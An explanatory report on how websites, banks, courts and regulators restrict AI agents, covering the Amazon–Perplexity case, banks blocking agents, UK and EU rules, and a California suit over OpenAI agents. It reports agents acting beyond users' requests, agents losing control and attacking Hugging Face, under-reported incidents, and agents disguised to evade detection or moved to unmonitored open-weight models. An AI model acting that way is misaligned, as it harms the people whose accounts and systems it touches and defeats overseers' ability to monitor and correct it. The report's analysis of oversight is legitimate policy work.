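Website operators can track how quickly a visitor clicks, which pages it opens and what it tries to buy. They can slow the visitor down, make it solve a puzzle, close its account or block it. All of this gets harder when an agent uses a customer's own account and browses like a person, and puzzles meant to stop software will probably work less well as models improve.

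A site could admit only agents that sign their requests, but dishonest builders would probably disguise their agents as human visitors. Honest builders have more reason to sign if the site offers them something in return, such as access to an API. Chan and colleagues expect many builders to prefer an API because it is faster and easier to use than the web pages.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, but Perplexity then resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon after finding "strong evidence" that it broke the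 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether an agent acting for a user can legally access an online platform. To win under the Act, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The court thought Amazon would probably fail. It reasoned that Comet needs a user's direction to shop, so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

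The court also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon could still win the lawsuit, which continues in the trial court.

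The ruling reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concerned a temporary order under a federal and a California computer-access law. The article's headline summary, that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic, goes further than the ruling. Amazon can still try to block Perplexity's Comet with software. The court's reasoning also depends on a user having directed the agent, so it may not protect a company whose agent enters someone else's site without being told to.

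Amazon says the agent is a security risk, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to block customers from using agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. A website can therefore misuse its power to refuse agents for commercial reasons, just as a provider can.

### Banks

Banks have more control than shops, because they already check who is logging in and whether a payment looks unusual. On 22 October Axios reported that large US banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. Many customers had given the agent their username and password. NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts* cites an industry source who said banks usually flag and block such transactions, but cannot call them unauthorised if the customer shared the login.

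Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describe how the banks' responses differ.

| Institution | What it restricts | What it allows or is developing |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | No exception reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that use customers' logins | Tools to manage the risks of agents |
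| Citi | Agent logins and transactions on its digital platforms | Read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to customer accounts | Ways to ensure that a person authorises payments |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Meta's Muse | Connections for checking balances and doing research, but not moving money |

Read-only access is a sensible compromise because an agent that can only read an account cannot empty it, though it may still leak private information. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The protection comes from the permissions Schwab sets, because the protocol does not make a connection read-only by itself.

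There is little evidence of harm so far. Some agents reportedly tried to do things their users had not asked for, and some contacted banks' call centres, which a website block does not prevent. But Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK reports that Rick Wurster, who runs Schwab, put the weekly number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties".

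These figures count only the agents that banks noticed. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that agents with customers' logins are becoming harder to tell from people. A bank could ask the customer to confirm each payment on their phone, but this won't help if the customer has also given the agent access to the phone.

It is also unclear who pays when an agent makes a transfer that nobody intended. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is developing protocols to settle who is liable for payments an agent authorises. Wells Fargo plans to put the risk on customers by warning in its terms that using any AI agent is "at your own risk", according to Wired, as reported by the Czech broadcaster ČT24. This warning gives customers a reason to be careful, but it gives builders no reason to improve their agents' security,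 which customers are badly placed to judge.

ČT24 also cites a Reuters report that banks have tightened control over their agents since the break-in at Hugging Face. Some now limit how long an agent can run, keep it away from critical systems and give it its own login with specific permissions. They are considering a "red button" that would immediately disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent. A bank can enforce all these limits on its own network, including on agents it bought from someone else.

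Companies also restrict agents through contracts with their suppliers. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* says that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all. A buyer can end the contract if it discovers a breach, but it can rarely inspect the supplier's systems. A blanket ban also covers an agent that only schedules the supplier's own deliveries and never accesses the buyer's data.

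### Who is responsible under UK law

On 30 October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and communications regulator, Ofcom, issued a joint statement on agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the regulators welcomed agents that shop or deal with businesses for a user, but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They said existing law applies, and that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

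The CMA had taken the same position in March. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* explains that a business is responsible for its agents even if a third party designed or supplied them. A shop whose agent misleads customers about refunds therefore cannot excuse itself by blaming the agent's builder. *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (Black, 2026) notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual turnover.

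This is clear for the customer, who has one company to complain to, but it leaves that company to recover its losses from its suppliers. Responsibility for personal data is less clear. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that separate organisations may supply the model, the software that directs it, the tools and the data. This makes it much harder to decide which of them controls the use of someone's data and which only processes it for another.

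The regulators have since acted on Muse, an agent Meta launched in the UK in November. On 16 November they wrote to ministers that companies should meet the applicable rules before launching a personal agent and check later changes against them. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that on 24 November the CMA confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions with the regulator. The ICO said Meta had agreed to a voluntary arrangement for monitoring and reporting.

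Reviewing an agent once before launch is not enough, because an update can change what it does. For example, an assistant that explains household spending might later recommend loans, and its provider might then need the FCA's authorisation. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA also asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent. Firms should be able to establish whether they are dealing with an agent and what its user has allowed it to do, and identifiers would be very useful for this.

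Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the ICO will publish more detailed guidance on data in spring 2027. Even then, regulators will have much less influence over a hobbyist who installs an open-source agent at home, because most of these duties fall on businesses. Regulators also depend largely on what companies disclose and on complaints from people who may not know that an agent was involved.

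### The EU, China and Singapore

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that sells a system built on the model, and the organisation that uses the system. The model's provider must give builders enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training's computing power. Someone who only writes a scaffold does not train the model, so the model's provider keeps those duties.

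The builder's duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. An agent sold for screening job applicants counts as high-risk, so its builder will have to manage its risks and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The employer using it will have to assign someone to oversee it, though none of these high-risk duties apply yet. The builder of a general assistant that books travel has far fewer obligations.

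This scheme fits general-purpose agents badly. A small firm that uses a general assistant to rank job applicants may take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, perhaps without realising it, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. The rule holds the firm responsible for choosing a high-risk use, but the firm may know the least about how the agent works.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI put duties on anyone who offers a service to the public, which can include a company that builds its product on another firm's model. The rules exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so they largely do not cover an agent that a company uses only internally.

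Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. Careful organisations will probably find it useful, but it gives officials no new power over organisations that don't follow it.

### California's suit and Arizona's investigation

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and over other incidents. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. It wants the court to impose financial penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. Both claims rest on general law,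 so the state did not have to wait for a statute about agents.

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If so, the investigation has already produced information that OpenAI did not disclose voluntarily. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

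The state still has to prove its case. Any ruling may have little bearing on third-party agents, because OpenAI trained the models, built the test and ran the agents. If a customer had run them instead, OpenAI could have pointed to the customer's instructions and permissions. The Ninth Circuit accepted a somewhat similar argument from Perplexity, though under a different law.

Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" (Reuters, *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*). She did not name the other companies or the banks. The investigation is separate from the consumer-fraud suit she brought in October over the design of ChatGPT.

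Mayes has not said publicly what the agents did. If customers gave the agents their passwords, as in many of the cases banks described in October, "infiltration" would be a poor word for it and a crime might be hard to prove. It would be much more serious if an agent broke in by itself. Courts and prosecutors can demand records that a bank or website would never see, but they usually act after the damage is done and need a defendant they can reach.

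### Moving to open-weight models

A user banned by a provider can still run an agent on an open-weight model. Scaffolds like OpenClaw can connect to many models, so switching may take little more than a change of settings. When Anthropic stopped covering outside agents under its flat-fee subscriptions, some users looked into running models at home, mostly to save money. A criminal whose account Anthropic had closed would have the same option.

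A provider can't monitor users who leave its service. Anthropic could detect the GTG-1002 espionage campaign only because the attackers used Claude. Honest users who leave also lose the warning a provider could give if it saw in the model's traffic that an attacker had hijacked their agent.

Some agents that use open-weight models can still be controlled, because many people pay a hosting company to run the model. The hosting company receives the same requests a provider would, so it can monitor them and close accounts. But several companies may host the same model, and a customer banned by one can try another. Rules that applied to all hosting companies would work better, though some of these companies would probably be in countries that did not adopt them.

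Other customers rent computers in the cloud and run the model themselves. The cloud company normally knows who pays and how much computing they use, but not what the agent is doing. It can shut down the machines after a complaint. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies look for very large deployments and ask those customers to show that they use identifiers or keep logs. This search would miss a single agent on one rented machine. Closer surveillance would give a few large cloud companies a view of much of society's activity, which Chan and colleagues regard as a serious risk.

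A site that distributes models can remove a file or require an account to download it, but neither measure affects existing copies. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and the model's owner can sue a business that ignores the terms, but a licence will not deter someone planning an extortion campaign. Many open-weight models also come with standard licences, such as MIT's, that do not forbid harmful uses.

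A model's provider cannot control an agent that runs a downloaded copy on private hardware. A bank or website can still refuse the agent's requests, but it cannot stop an agent from writing malware or planning a crime without contacting anyone.

### Does this make restrictions pointless?

Some critics argue that restricting hosted models is pointless because it inconveniences honest users and sends malicious ones to models that nobody monitors. A restriction can do more harm than good, depending on how many malicious users switch and how capable the unmonitored models are.

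Suppose 100 criminals run agents on a hosted model. The provider's monitoring stops 60 of them and the other 40 succeed. The provider then bans all third-party agents and enforces the ban perfectly. Thirty criminals give up and the other 70 move to an open-weight model. If agents on that model succeed half as often as unmonitored agents on the hosted one, 35 criminals succeed, five fewer than before the ban. If they succeed 80% as often, 56 criminals succeed, 16 more than before the ban.

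In general, let s be the share who move, q the open-weight model's success rate compared with the hosted model's, and m the share that monitoring would have stopped. The ban reduces the number of successful criminals only if

s × q < 1 − m

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the inequality shows that a ban helps least where monitoring already works well, and that a ban can help at first and become harmful later, because q rises as open-weight models improve.

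The reply to the critics is that q is still low for the most demanding tasks. Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which excludes many amateurs and pushes others to rent computing from a company that can identify them. Setting up such a system takes skill and time as well. These obstacles may stop an inexperienced criminal, though not a well-funded state.

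The critics have the better argument about ordinary crime. Anthropic's investigations found criminals and spies doing serious damage with models weaker than its best, and open-weight models can increasingly do the same work. Barring third-party agents from hosted models of that strength would mostly push offenders to other models and take useful software away from everyone else. It is likely to prevent more harm if offenders stay where a provider can monitor them while banks and websites tighten their own controls.
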